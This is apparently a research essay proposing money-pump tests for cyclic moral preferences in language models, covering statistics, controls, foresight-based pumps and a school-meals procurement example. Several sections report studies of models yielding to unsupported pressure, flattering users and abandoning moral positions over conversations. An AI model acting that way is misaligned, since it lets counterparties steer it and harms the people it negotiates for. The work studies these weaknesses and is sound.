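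The test includes announced offers because Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard money pump, although he argues that other versions work against agents who use it. To work out what a model with foresight should do, we start from the last offer. If the model held B98, it would swap it for A97, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A97 instead of C99. The model prefers C99, which has the programme it ranks higher and two more treatments, so it should refuse the second offer. It should therefore accept the first offer, because it would end up with C99, which it prefers to A100.

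A model with foresight should therefore accept the first swap and refuse the second. A model that refuses every swap as soon as it sees the list isn't reasoning this way, and may distrust the counterparty.

Models that can reason before answering should be tested in each arm with reasoning on and off. Wasson and colleagues suggest comparing choices read from token probabilities with choices taken from full replies, and both ways of measuring choices would work here.

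### Controls

The simplest control is to offer the model a swap that only makes the outcome worse, such as A99 in exchange for A100. The model has already shown that it prefers to treat more people, so if it accepts, it is probably just going along with the counterparty. If a model often accepts this swap, its losses in other trades may also reflect compliance rather than cyclic preferences.

She should also run the loop backwards, from A to B to C and back to A. A model that acts on its cyclic preferences should refuse the first offer, because it prefers A to B. A model that simply accepts whatever trade it is offered will complete the loop in either direction.

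Free swaps show how much the price affects the model's choices. If a model completes the loop when swaps are free but stops once a swap requires giving up a treatment, its preferences are cyclic, but nobody can profit from them at that price. If it refuses even the free swaps, it may favor whatever it currently holds, or it may refuse to trade patients' care at all. Completing a free loop isn't a loss, since the model ends with A100.

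Finally, she needs triples that the model ranks consistently, such as B above C above A. When given the same three offers, the model should accept the first two and refuse the third, because it ranks B above A. Cyclic and acyclic triples should therefore differ only at the third offer, so two acceptances in a row are not evidence of a cycle.

The acyclic triples used as controls should have preferences about as weak as those in the cyclic triples. Cycles are most common among near ties, so controls with clear rankings would look more orderly just because the choices were easier.

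### Why a loss doesn't prove a cycle

Suppose the counterparty repeats each offer until the model accepts it, and the model's answers are independent. If the model accepts with probability p and loses e with each swap, it loses p × e per offer on average. A model with a strong cycle that accepts 90% of the time loses 0.9e per offer. A model that accepts or refuses at random with equal probability has no preferences to exploit, but it still loses 0.5e per offer. If each swap loses one treatment, then after 60 offers the first model has lost about 54 treatments and the second about 30.

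Each completed loop costs the model 3e, whatever its reason for accepting the trades. The model with cyclic preferences needs about 3.3 offers to complete a loop, and the coin-tosser needs six. The rate of loss therefore measures how readily a model accepts offers, but not why it accepts them.

Even a model with a consistent ranking will lose treatments if it sometimes makes mistakes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be its probabilities of accepting the three swaps. A loop takes 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ offers on average, so the loss per offer is

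3e / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃).

If the model ranks B above C above A and goes against its ranking one time in ten, it accepts the swaps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and loses about 0.25e per offer. A counterparty that kept making offers could use up the whole grant.

Ending the session at the first refusal reduces these losses, but it doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A model that accepts offers by coin toss still completes a loop in one session out of eight. A compliant model that accepts 90% of all offers completes it 73% of the time, as does a model that accepts 90% because its preferences are strongly cyclic.

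### A statistic that cancels reluctance

A better measure compares the two directions round the loop. The odds of acceptance are the probability of accepting divided by the probability of refusing, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. Write L(X→Y) for the natural logarithm of the odds that a model holding X will accept Y. The statistic is

D = [L(A→C) + L(C→B) + L(B→A)] − [L(A→B) + L(B→C) + L(C→A)].

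The swaps in the first bracket follow the cycle, and those in the second go against it.

Suppose the model has a fixed ranking, with a score u for each programme, and that its choices contain logistic noise. This means that the log-odds of accepting a swap rise one for one with the gain in score. Suppose it also has a constant reluctance to trade, r, which includes the cost of the swap. Then

L(X→Y) = u(Y) − u(X) − r.

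In the forward direction, the model gains each programme once and gives it up once, so the scores cancel and the sum is −3r. The backward sum is also −3r, for the same reason. D is therefore −3r − (−3r) = 0, whatever the scores are and however reluctant the model is to trade.

Subtracting the backward sum from the forward sum removes the effect of a general bias towards trading. A model with this bias would have a negative r, so its forward sum would be positive even if it ranked the programmes consistently. The subtraction also removes any extra bias towards keeping a particular programme, because the model gives up each programme once in each direction.

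Suppose the model ranks B above C above A. Its odds of choosing C over A are 9, as are its odds of choosing B over C. With logistic noise, odds multiply along a ranking, so its odds of choosing B over A are 81. If the model is not reluctant to trade, its odds of accepting the forward swaps are 9, 9 and 1/81. Their product is 1, so their logarithms add up to zero. The backward odds are 81, 1/9 and 1/9, which also multiply to 1, so D is zero. If reluctance halves all six odds, both products become 1/8, and D is still zero.

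If a model accepts each swap with probability 0.9 going forwards and 0.1 going backwards, its forward sum is 3 × ln 9, or about 6.6, and its backward sum is about −6.6, so D is about 13.2.

| Model | Accepts forwards | Accepts backwards | Loss per forward offer | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cycle | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9e | 13.2 |
| Accepts almost anything | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9e | 0 |
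| Tosses a coin | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5e | 0 |
| Ranking with odds of 9, 9 and 81 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.012 | 0.988, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.04e | 0 |

The idea behind D comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, where the logistic model is called the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain that it can be derived by requiring odds to multiply along a chain. An equivalent requirement, the product rule, is that the cycle "i beats j, j beats k, k beats i" must be as probable as its reverse. *The Network HHD* (2020) calls a tournament "arbitrage free" if its log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, and proves that arbitrage-free tournaments are exactly those that fit the Bradley–Terry model.

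*Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) applies the product rule to the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which is closer to a trade. But the products in the two directions no longer match if the model is biased against moving. If all the odds in the ranking above are halved, the product of the three acceptance probabilities is about 0.0041 forwards and 0.0027 backwards, which could be mistaken for a slight cycle. D avoids this by using odds.

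To calculate D, the researcher needs all six acceptance probabilities, so she should make each offer on its own in a fresh context. If she ended a session at the first refusal, the model would often never reach the later offers. The model should start each context with a programme of 100 treatments, so that it gives up the same number of treatments for a trade in either direction.

With 100 independent answers to each of the six offers, the standard error of D is about 0.8 for the strong cycle. For a weak cycle, in which the model accepts each forward offer with probability 0.6 and each backward offer with probability 0.4, D is about 2.4 and its standard error is about 0.5, so 600 answers are enough to detect the cycle. If the model accepts an offer every time, adding one half to the counts of acceptances and refusals keeps the log-odds finite. If answers depend heavily on wording, the researcher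 should treat each wording as one observation, which makes the standard error larger.

### Where the statistic can mislead

D is exactly zero for a fixed ranking only if the noise is logistic. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses normally distributed noise. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well, but they differ when one option is much better than another. Suppose a language model with normal noise picks C over A 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. It will then pick B over A about 99.5% of the time. Those odds are about 192 to 1, compared with 81 to 1 under logistic noise, and D is about −1.7.

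A constant error rate causes a bigger problem. If a model follows its ranking 90% of the time on every pair, however far apart the options are, D is about 4.4, and at 99% it is about 9.2. Both exceed the 2.4 for a weak but real cycle, so a large D alone doesn't prove that a model has a cycle.

The researcher can guard against this by checking the three pairs separately. For each pair, she subtracts the log-odds of the backward swap from the log-odds of the forward swap. In a real cycle, all three differences are positive. In the model with a constant 10% error rate, they are 4.4, 4.4 and −4.4.

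This check works even if the noise isn't logistic. It assumes only that the model's reluctance to swap is constant and that the model is more likely to accept a swap that offers a larger gain in score. The difference for a pair is then positive only if the forward swap leads to the higher-scoring programme. Three positive differences would require u(C) > u(A), u(B) > u(C) and u(A) > u(B), which is impossible. The signs of the three differences are therefore better evidence for a cycle than the size of D.

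Researchers with more than three options can use related methods. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures each pair's intransitivity as the distance, in log-odds, between its actual probability and the probability the Bradley–Terry model implies. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates comparisons into a part that a ranking can explain and a part that comes from cycles. This separation works for either type of noise, but the researcher must still choose one type to convert probabilities into score differences.

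D also assumes that each answer depends only on what the model holds and what the counterparty offers. Offering each trade in a fresh context guarantees this, but a conversation doesn't, because the model sees its earlier answers. If each acceptance makes the next one more likely, equally in both directions, the effect cancels. But if the model explains its move from A to C by saying that the sickest patients should come first, that reason may affect its next answer. The model would give different reasons going backwards, so their effects wouldn't cancel.

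A researcher can check for this by using acceptance rates from fresh contexts to predict how often the model will complete a loop in conversation. If the model accepts each forward offer 90% of the time in a fresh context, it should complete 73% of loops. If it completes only 40% in conversation, the history matters and D doesn't describe how the model trades there.

### What to report

The report of an experiment should include four outcomes for every arm and control:

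- **Loops completed:** the share of sessions in which the model returns to the programme it started with.
- **Concession lost:** the number of treatments it gave up, including in sessions that ended partway round.
- **Stopping point:** which offer the model refused, if any.
- **Final comparison:** whether the model would rather have its first position or its last.

The point at which a model stops trading can help explain why it refused. A model that stops at the first offer may reject any trade in patients' care, while one that stops at the third may have detected that it was about to pay for what it had at the start. To tell whether the model detected this, the researcher needs to code its replies separately.

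She should ask the model to choose between A100 and A97 twice, once at the end of the conversation and once in a fresh context. If the model ended the trades with A97 but picks A100 both times, it has an own-standards loss. If it picks A100 in the fresh context but A97 in the conversation, the trading may have changed its preference, or it may be giving an answer that fits its earlier choices. She should report both answers and the one it gave before the trading began.

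The number of triples searched also matters. A model that loses treatments on cycles in three of 1,140 triples can be exploited, but only by someone who can find those cycles.

### The money pump index

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, designed the money pump index for shoppers. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x at prices p when she could have bought x′ for less, and later buys x′ at prices p′ when she could have bought x for less. An arbitrageur who knew her habits could buy the opposite bundle each time and sell her the one she wanted. Writing p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p, the arbitrageur's profit would be

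p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x).

The index is this profit divided by what the shopper spent, p·x + p′·x′. For longer cycles, it is the total profit divided by the total spending across all purchases.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which could also be treatments in programmes A and C. When A costs $1 and C costs $2, the buyer takes one of A and two of C. When the prices are reversed, it takes two of A and one of C. It spends $5 each time, although the other bundle would have cost $4. The arbitrageur makes $2 out of the $10 the buyer spends, so the index is 20%.

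Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 made choices that contradicted each other, but the index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. Echenique and colleagues then tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the contradictions, and could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. Their test tends to reject too rarely, so this doesn't show that the households were rational. But like the coin-tosser's losses, the result illustrates that choices can look exploitable just because they contain noise.

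Data with many purchases also contain a huge number of possible cycles: Echenique and colleagues count about 4.4 × 10²⁵ for 26 observations. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains that calculating the exact average index over all cycles that violate the consistency test is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known, so he estimates it by random sampling. In his small example, three purchases contain three such cycles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, for an average of about 19%.

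The index can't be calculated from ordinary pairwise moral choices, because every term in the formula needs a price. It also requires a budget, since buying x shows that a shopper prefers it to x′ only if she could have afforded x′. When Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two violations was worse, neither option had a price and the models had no budget.

A researcher could avoid this problem by giving the model a budget, setting a price for treatments in each programme, and asking how many it would buy as the prices change. Andrews proposes tests of this kind for language models, though not specifically for moral choices. He points out that money pump indices are positive exactly when choices fail the standard test of consistency, whereas choices that fail can still get a perfect score on the efficiency index, a common alternative. However, a small change in what the model buys can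 make a money pump index jump.

The loss would still be hypothetical, since Echenique and colleagues' arbitrageur is "a fictional character". A model might make inconsistent purchases and still refuse the trades that would exploit them, so the index could not replace the sequence of offers.

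## Whether a model can notice the chain and refuse it

When the counterparty offers A97 in exchange for B98, a model might refuse because it notices that it would return to the programme it started with, but with three fewer treatments. It might also refuse because it objects to trading patients' care, because it now ranks B above A, or because random sampling produced the answer "keep". A count of completed loops does not distinguish between these reasons.

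### Four ways to stop

A model notices the loop if it recognises that the swaps lead back to the starting programme with fewer treatments. It may notice this and accept anyway. A researcher can test for noticing by asking, just before the third offer, what the model held at the start and what it will hold if it accepts. The question could draw the model's attention to the loop, so she should copy the conversation, ask the question in one copy and make the offer in the other.

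Refusing the next offer is easier to observe but shows less. A model that randomly accepts each offer with 90% probability still refuses at least once in 27% of three-offer sessions. Even a model that refuses because it noticed the chain may keep the same preferences. Levy discusses Frederic Schick's suggestion that Mr. S. might "get the drift" after two trades and refuse to deal any further. Mr. S. would stop paying, but his preferences would still be cyclic, and a new department head could start the trades again.

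A model could instead revise a comparison so that the cycle disappears. After two swaps, it might decide that one point of severity matters after all. It would then rank C above B and B above A, and so refuse A97. To check for this, the researcher asks for all three comparisons again, both in the conversation and in a fresh context. If the cycle is gone in the conversation but remains in the fresh context, the next counterparty can still exploit it.

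Some answers will change even if the model hasn't reconsidered anything. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgments of moral dilemmas from four models, whose answers changed on 4–13% of repeated questions. If three comparisons changed independently at those rates, a stable cycle would seem to disappear 12–34% of the time. Researchers therefore need to ask each question several times, both before and after the trades.

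A model that refuses all trades will also turn down an offer of 150 treatments for 100 in the same programme. No counterparty can pump it, but a preference cycle can leave a model worse off even if it never accepts a bad trade. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a chain in which every swap leads to an option the agent likes less but comes with a small reward. In the grant example, the counterparty would offer to move the grant from A100 to B101, then to C102, then to A103. The model could end up with three more treatments in its original programme, but it ranks A100 above B101, so it refuses the first swap. Looking ahead doesn't help, because it would also keep C102 rather than take A103, and B101 rather than take C102.

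### Looking ahead

A model that knows all three offers and reasons backwards from the last one accepts C99 and refuses B98, so it ends with a programme it prefers to A. The announced-offers arm of the proposed test assumes this behaviour.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes a simpler kind of foresight. The agent thinks that if she starts trading, she will eventually end up with what she has now but less money, so she refuses the first trade. In the grant example, the model would expect to end with A97 and therefore keep A100.

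The two kinds of foresight lead to different choices about the first offer because they rest on different predictions. In the simpler kind, the prediction is that an agent who starts trading will continue to the end, so refusing the first offer makes sense. But if the model will still be looking ahead when the second offer arrives, it can stop there, and the first swap is safe. The simpler prediction may be realistic for a model trained to be agreeable.

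Even an agent that knows every offer may complete the cycle. Gustafsson describes "naive" choosers, who consider all the possible outcomes, pick one worth aiming for, and start without asking whether they will stick to the plan. One plausible rule for choosing a goal allows such an agent to aim for A100, C99 or B98. It excludes only A97, because A100 beats A97 and also beats everything that A97 beats. Suppose a model aims for B98 and gets it. A100 is no longer available, so the model compares B98 with A97, prefers A97, and swaps. A model could easily do this after writing out a sensible plan.

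### A pump for agents with foresight

Backward reasoning protects the model in the standard pump because a refusal ends the trading. Rabinowicz removes that protection by using a persistent counterparty, which makes three offers in total and repeats any offer the model refuses.

The model will accept any swap at the third and last offer, since each swap gives it something it prefers. If it holds C99 at the second offer, it will end with A97 by accepting or B98 by refusing, so it accepts. If it still holds A100 at the second offer, it will end with B98 by accepting or C99 by refusing, so it again accepts. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to A97 and refusing leads to B98. The model prefers A97, so it makes all three swaps.

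For this argument to work, the model must trust itself to keep choosing rationally when it predicts what would happen after a refusal, even though the argument implies that the refusal itself was irrational. An agent that had just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this difficulty with what they call the Upfront Money Pump. Here an acceptance ends the trading and a refusal leads to the next offer. Applied to the grant, the offers would be:

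1. Give up one treatment and keep programme A, which leaves A99.
2. If the model refuses, swap A100 for B100.
3. If it refuses that too, swap A100 for C100.

At the third offer, the model would take C100, which it prefers to A100. The second offer is therefore a choice between B100 and C100, and the model would take B100. The first offer is then a choice between A99 and B100. The model prefers A99, so it gives up one treatment to keep the programme it already has.

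The argument no longer depends on what the model would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The model would then reach the second offer with no reason to doubt its own rationality. It would take B100 there, because refusing would lead to C100 and so be irrational. But the model prefers A99 to B100, so refusing the first offer wasn't rational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the pump to longer cycles and larger losses. In their "ruinous" version, each offer is a cent cheaper than the one before, and the agent first pays over a million dollars for what it already has. This version works only if the agent's preferences stay the same however much it has paid.

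The upfront pump works only if the model knows about all three offers before it answers the first. A model that saw only the current offer would refuse to give up a treatment for nothing, refuse B100 because it prefers A, and accept C100. It would end with a programme it prefers and all 100 treatments. The standard pump exploits a model that considers each offer on its own, while the upfront pump exploits one that looks ahead, so a researcher who ran only the standard pump could wrongly conclude that a model that looks ahead can't be exploited.

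The upfront pump takes little extra work to run, because its first offer, A99 in exchange for A100, is already one of the controls in the proposed test. A model that accepts this offer only when it can see the later ones is probably reasoning backwards from them, while a model that accepts it either way is probably just going along with the counterparty.

### Three grants at once

Dougherty's own pump doesn't require the agent to predict its later choices. In his example, Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. The seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla plus a small payment, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. He makes each offer whether or not she accepts the others.

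Three yes-or-no decisions give eight possible outcomes, which Dougherty sorts into pairs that differ only in the first decision. In every pair, Jones gets a pint of strawberry if she accepts, or a pint of vanilla and a little more money if she refuses. She prefers to accept, whatever she does later, and the same is true of the other two trades. She therefore accepts all three and ends with the same three pints and less money. Foreseeing this doesn't help her, because refusing any single trade would leave her with something she likes less.

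In a moral version, the charity has a grant of 100 treatments with each of the three programmes. The counterparty offers to move one grant from A to C in exchange for one treatment, and to move one from C to B and one from B to A for nothing in return. If the model accepts all three moves, the charity again has one grant with each programme, but 299 treatments instead of 300.

The pump assumes that the agent's preference between two items doesn't depend on what else it holds. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences cycle when she has one pint but not when she has two or more. Moral preferences may often depend on other holdings in this way. A model that ranks C above A might still refuse to move A's grant to C, because A's patients would then get nothing and C's patients would get twice as much.

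The choices must also be causally independent. If accepting the first trade would make Jones accept the rest, and refusing it would make her refuse the rest, she should compare the outcome of accepting all three with that of refusing all three, and refuse. A language model's choices within a single conversation are unlikely to be independent, because it can see its earlier replies. They would be independent if the researcher made each offer in a separate context and fixed all the offers in advance. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think independence is hard to guarantee for any agent, because a choice made now can affect how rational the agent is later.

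### Keeping to a plan

An agent chooses resolutely if it settles on a plan and keeps to it even when a later offer looks better on its own. In the upfront pump, a resolute model would plan to refuse every offer, turn down C100 at the third offer, and keep A100 for free.

Rabinowicz thinks that an agent that can calculate and prefers more to less loses to a money pump only if it decides on the offers one at a time. If it chose a single response to the whole series, it would never choose the one that ends with A97. He concludes that people who want to decide things separately should avoid cyclic preferences. Making one decision for a whole series is often inconvenient and may need more self-control than people have.

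Isaac Levi objects that an agent facing the first offer can't control what it will do at the third, so keeping A100 was never an option. On his view, cyclic preferences may cost the agent something, as a tax would, but paying a tax isn't irrational. Rabinowicz replies that we can imagine an agent who could settle the whole series at once but doesn't, and that agent did have the better option available.

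Gustafsson asks how a resolute agent sticks to its plan. If it acts against its current preference, he thinks it is irrational, because that preference already takes account of everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the money pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what money-pump arguments are meant to show it should do. If adopting the plan makes it unable to accept later offers, it had the option to bind itself, which the original problem didn't include. And if it cares about keeping to plans, Gustafsson asks why a past decision should matter once the reasons for it have gone.

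These objections concern whether the agent is rational. The charity only wants to keep its treatments, and it can restrict the model from outside, for example with software that blocks any swap returning the grant to an earlier programme with fewer treatments. That would stop the third swap of the standard pump but leave the charity with B98, which the model ranks below A100. To avoid an own-standards loss, the model has to refuse the second offer, before the grant has returned to any earlier programme.

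### Remembering what it has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid such losses without satisfying all the axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent's choices fit the theory exactly when its preferences satisfy the axioms, but not that an agent who violates them will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

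Thornley's case is about incomplete preferences. A model with a preferential gap between programmes A and B could, as before, swap A100 for B100 and then B100 for A97. Thornley's rule prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose any option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The model has turned down A100, so it can't take A97 and keeps B100. It has no preference between B100 and A97, so following the rule doesn't go against its preferences.

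*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves several results for a closely related rule, under which an agent avoids plans that were worse than another acceptable plan when both were available. An agent that follows the rule never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, so they don't apply to a model that ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

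Defenders of completeness have several replies. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit to choices or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps in their preferences. A related worry is that an agent bound by its past choices will gradually come to act as if it could compare everything. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay and water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen either at the start. If an agent later meets options it hadn't known about, some of its gaps may close in practice, though the proofs limit how many. Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind on different grounds. A100 is no longer available when the agent is offered A97, and he doesn't see why an unavailable option should rule out an available one.

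With a strict cycle, Thornley's rule still blocks both pumps, but it makes the model act against its preferences. In the standard pump, the model prefers B98 to C99 but must refuse B98 because it has given up A100. In the upfront pump, it must refuse C100 at the last offer because it has already turned down B100.

The rule can also become impossible to follow. Suppose the model has refused B98 and the counterparty then offers A98 for C99. The model can't take A98, which it ranks below the A100 it gave up, and it can't keep C99, which it ranks below the B98 it refused.

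The table shows what the model ends up with in each pump.

| How the model chooses | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer on its own | A97 | C100 |
| Reasons backwards from the last offer | C99 | A99 |
| Plans to keep A and sticks to the plan | A100 | A100 |
| Follows Thornley's rule | C99 | A100 |

### What should reduce completed loops

If models can use any of these defences, showing them the trade history, announcing the offers in advance, and letting them reason should each reduce the number of standard loops they complete. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on moral trades.

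A model that looks back can follow Thornley's rule only if the prompt shows that it once held A100, so it should refuse B98 more often when the prompt summarises past swaps than when it says only that the model holds C99. A model that looks ahead should also stop at the second offer if the offers are announced, so a refusal there could come from either defence. Showing the history without announcing the offers rules out backward reasoning. In the upfront pump, announcing the offers should make a model with foresight more likely to give up a treatment. If announcements reduced acceptances equally in both pumps, they would probably just be making the model suspicious.

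Reasoning mode should help most when the model can see all the offers, because working backwards from the last one takes several steps. Reasoning has already made some models' pairwise choices more coherent. But it could also make a model easier to persuade.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) added social pressure to two-choice questions by telling nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Asking the models to reason first made them follow this pressure more often, whether or not the suggested answer matched the benchmark's. Instructing them to judge independently made them follow it less often in both cases.

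Under strong pressure, the models abandoned a correct moral answer 37.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 36.8% of the time. On factual questions, the rates were 31.8% and 40.2%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. However, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If the models couldn't predict which answers the benchmark counted as correct, they couldn't distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure either. The experiment is better evidence that an unsupported opinion can change a model's answer, although how often this happened varied widely among the nine models, all now old, from 10.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

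### Moral positions over many turns

A money pump also works only if the model's preferences last through the conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues tested something close to this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). They asked models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, had them discuss the questions with another model for up to ten rounds, and then asked again. In debates, each model argued for one side, and in persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind. The researchers also measured actions by asking the model what it would do or having it choose among software tools that implied different positions.

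| Model | Stated answers changed after debate | Stated answers changed after persuasion with information | Actions changed after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% |

These figures pool the moral dilemmas with safety queries on which one model had initially complied and the other had refused. They also include any changes that would have occurred if the researchers had only repeated the question, but inconsistency at the rates van Nuenen found wouldn't explain most of the shifts.

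Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion for GPT-5 and Claude. The models' stated answers changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Accepting a swap is an action, so a model's stated comparisons could look settled while its willingness to trade was still changing.

The counterparty in the proposed test makes offers without arguing for them, so smaller shifts are likely. Models changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers to political questions when they only read long texts, and between 1.7% and 10.8% when they did their own research.

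*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of them and reached agreement later on another 24.5%, so at least one model changed its verdict in about 72% of their initial disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash resolved about 63% of theirs.

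*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports much more stability. Models played characters with assigned values through repeated conversations, and the experimenters checked whether each character's overall values had moved. By the strict criterion, only 1.9% of characters had moved for GPT-4o and 6.4% for Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. But the study compared the first two conversations with the complete history, including those two, and this overlap makes small changes harder to see. A character's broad values can also stay the same while its preference between two particular programmes changes. A preference cycle depends on those narrow comparisons, so the debate results are the better guide to whether it would last.

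### Agreeableness, consistency and recognising the test

Agreeableness usually makes a model accept swaps, but it can also be mistaken for resistance. For example, a model may refuse a swap because the counterparty added "you may want to think carefully about this one."

Single-question tests can underestimate how agreeable a model is. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked models' replies for flattery and similar faults, first on opening messages and then through whole conversations. Every model tested both ways was more likely to show at least one fault in a conversation than in its reply to an opening message, partly because a conversation has more replies to check. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place on opening messages to 14th of 16 in conversation, and flattery was one of the main reasons.

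A model can also give steady answers while agreeing with whoever is speaking. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions. When the options swapped places, it changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% after. But it still sided with whichever party described the conflict in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. A model like this could pass the order checks in the proposed test and still accept whatever its counterparty wanted.

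Trying to stay consistent with its earlier reasons can lead a model either to refuse the swap back to A or to accept it. If the model explained the move from A to C by saying that the sickest patients should come first, that reason counts against returning to A. If it explained the move from C to B by saying that small differences in severity don't matter and B's patients had waited longer, the same reason favours returning to A. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) measures reversals by getting a model to commit to an answer before disagreeing with it. A researcher could adapt this method by asking for reasons in some sessions and only for "keep" or "swap" in others.

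A model may also recognise the test. Textbooks and encyclopedias describe money pumps, so its training data probably includes examples of agents who pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. The model might refuse the last swap because it recognises the pattern, but still miss a less familiar loop. Or it might infer that the researcher wants to see a loop and complete one to be helpful. Longer cycles, unequal payments and unrelated material between offers would make the pattern harder to recognise.

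### Testing for noticing without relying on the model's reasons

Coders should count a model as having noticed the chain only if it mentions the lost treatments as well as the return to the starting point, since a model could write "this would put us back where we started" and still accept. They should also read the reasoning without seeing the final answer, because knowing that the model refused could make vague remarks look perceptive.

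Even a clear statement may not explain the choice, because a model can write a reason that fits an answer it was already likely to give, or leave out what made the difference. The researcher can get better evidence by changing the history. In half the sessions, the grant has moved from A to C to B. In the other half, it has moved from a fourth programme, D, to C to B. In both, the model now holds B98 and receives an offer of A97, but accepting would return the grant to its starting programme only in the first history. The histories contain the same number of acceptances and the same cost, so agreeableness and the habit of saying yes should have similar effects in both.

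If the model refuses 60% of the time when the grant started with A and 20% when it started with D, it is responding to the loop. With 100 sessions of each kind, the standard error of that 40-point difference is about six points. A model that recognised the textbook money-pump story would show the same difference, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with the disguised loops.

She can then check the written reasons against the choices. If the model refuses equally often in both conditions but mentions the return to A whenever the grant started there, the return probably isn't why it refused. If it refuses more often after starting with A but never mentions the return, it is responding to something its written reasoning leaves out.

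## What exploitability means for agents that negotiate over values

A model with cyclic moral preferences loses something in a negotiation only if the counterparty can exploit the cycle. To do that, the counterparty must be able to make several offers, and it must know or be able to find out which swaps the model will accept. The model must have the authority to give things up, and earlier swaps must be reversible. The counterparty must also gain more than it spends on bargaining.

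### A contract for school meals

Suppose a city hires a company to supply school meals and uses a model as its procurement agent. The budget covers one of three commitments beyond the legal minimum: safer kitchen machines, electric delivery vans, or a kitchen in the city that would employ 40 local people. The draft contract promises the safer machines and 1,000 free meals a day for children whose families can't pay.

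The agent answers to three departments, each with a consistent ranking:

| Department | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Worker safety | Emissions | Local jobs |
| Environment | Emissions | Local jobs | Worker safety |
| Employment | Local jobs | Worker safety | Emissions |

The agent prefers whichever commitment two of the three departments prefer. It therefore ranks safety above emissions, emissions above jobs, and jobs above safety. All three departments want more free meals, but none would accept a lower-ranked commitment to save ten meals.

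The supplier proposes three revisions, each of which removes ten free meals from the contract. The first replaces the safer machines with the local kitchen, which Environment and Employment prefer. The second replaces the local kitchen with electric vans, which Health and Environment prefer. The third replaces the vans with the safer machines, which Health and Employment prefer. The city ends up with its original contract, but with 970 free meals instead of 1,000, which every department considers worse.

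This plan depends on the agent's authority to cut meals. If the agent could change the commitment but not the number of meals, the supplier would gain nothing by going round the loop, though it could still steer the city towards whichever commitment was cheapest to provide. A limit of ten meals in total would stop the second revision, but a limit of ten meals per revision would allow all three cuts.

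The loss also depends on the number of revisions. After one revision, the city has the local kitchen and 990 meals, which the agent prefers to the original. After two, it has the vans and 980 meals, which the agent ranks below the original, so the agent is already worse off by its own standards. A tender that allowed only one revision would prevent this loss.

A supplier can exploit the agent without knowing its comparisons in advance, unless a refusal ends the talks or puts the city on its guard. At each stage the supplier has only two other commitments to offer, and the agent refuses only one of them. A supplier who knew nothing about the departments could try both and would need at most six offers instead of three.

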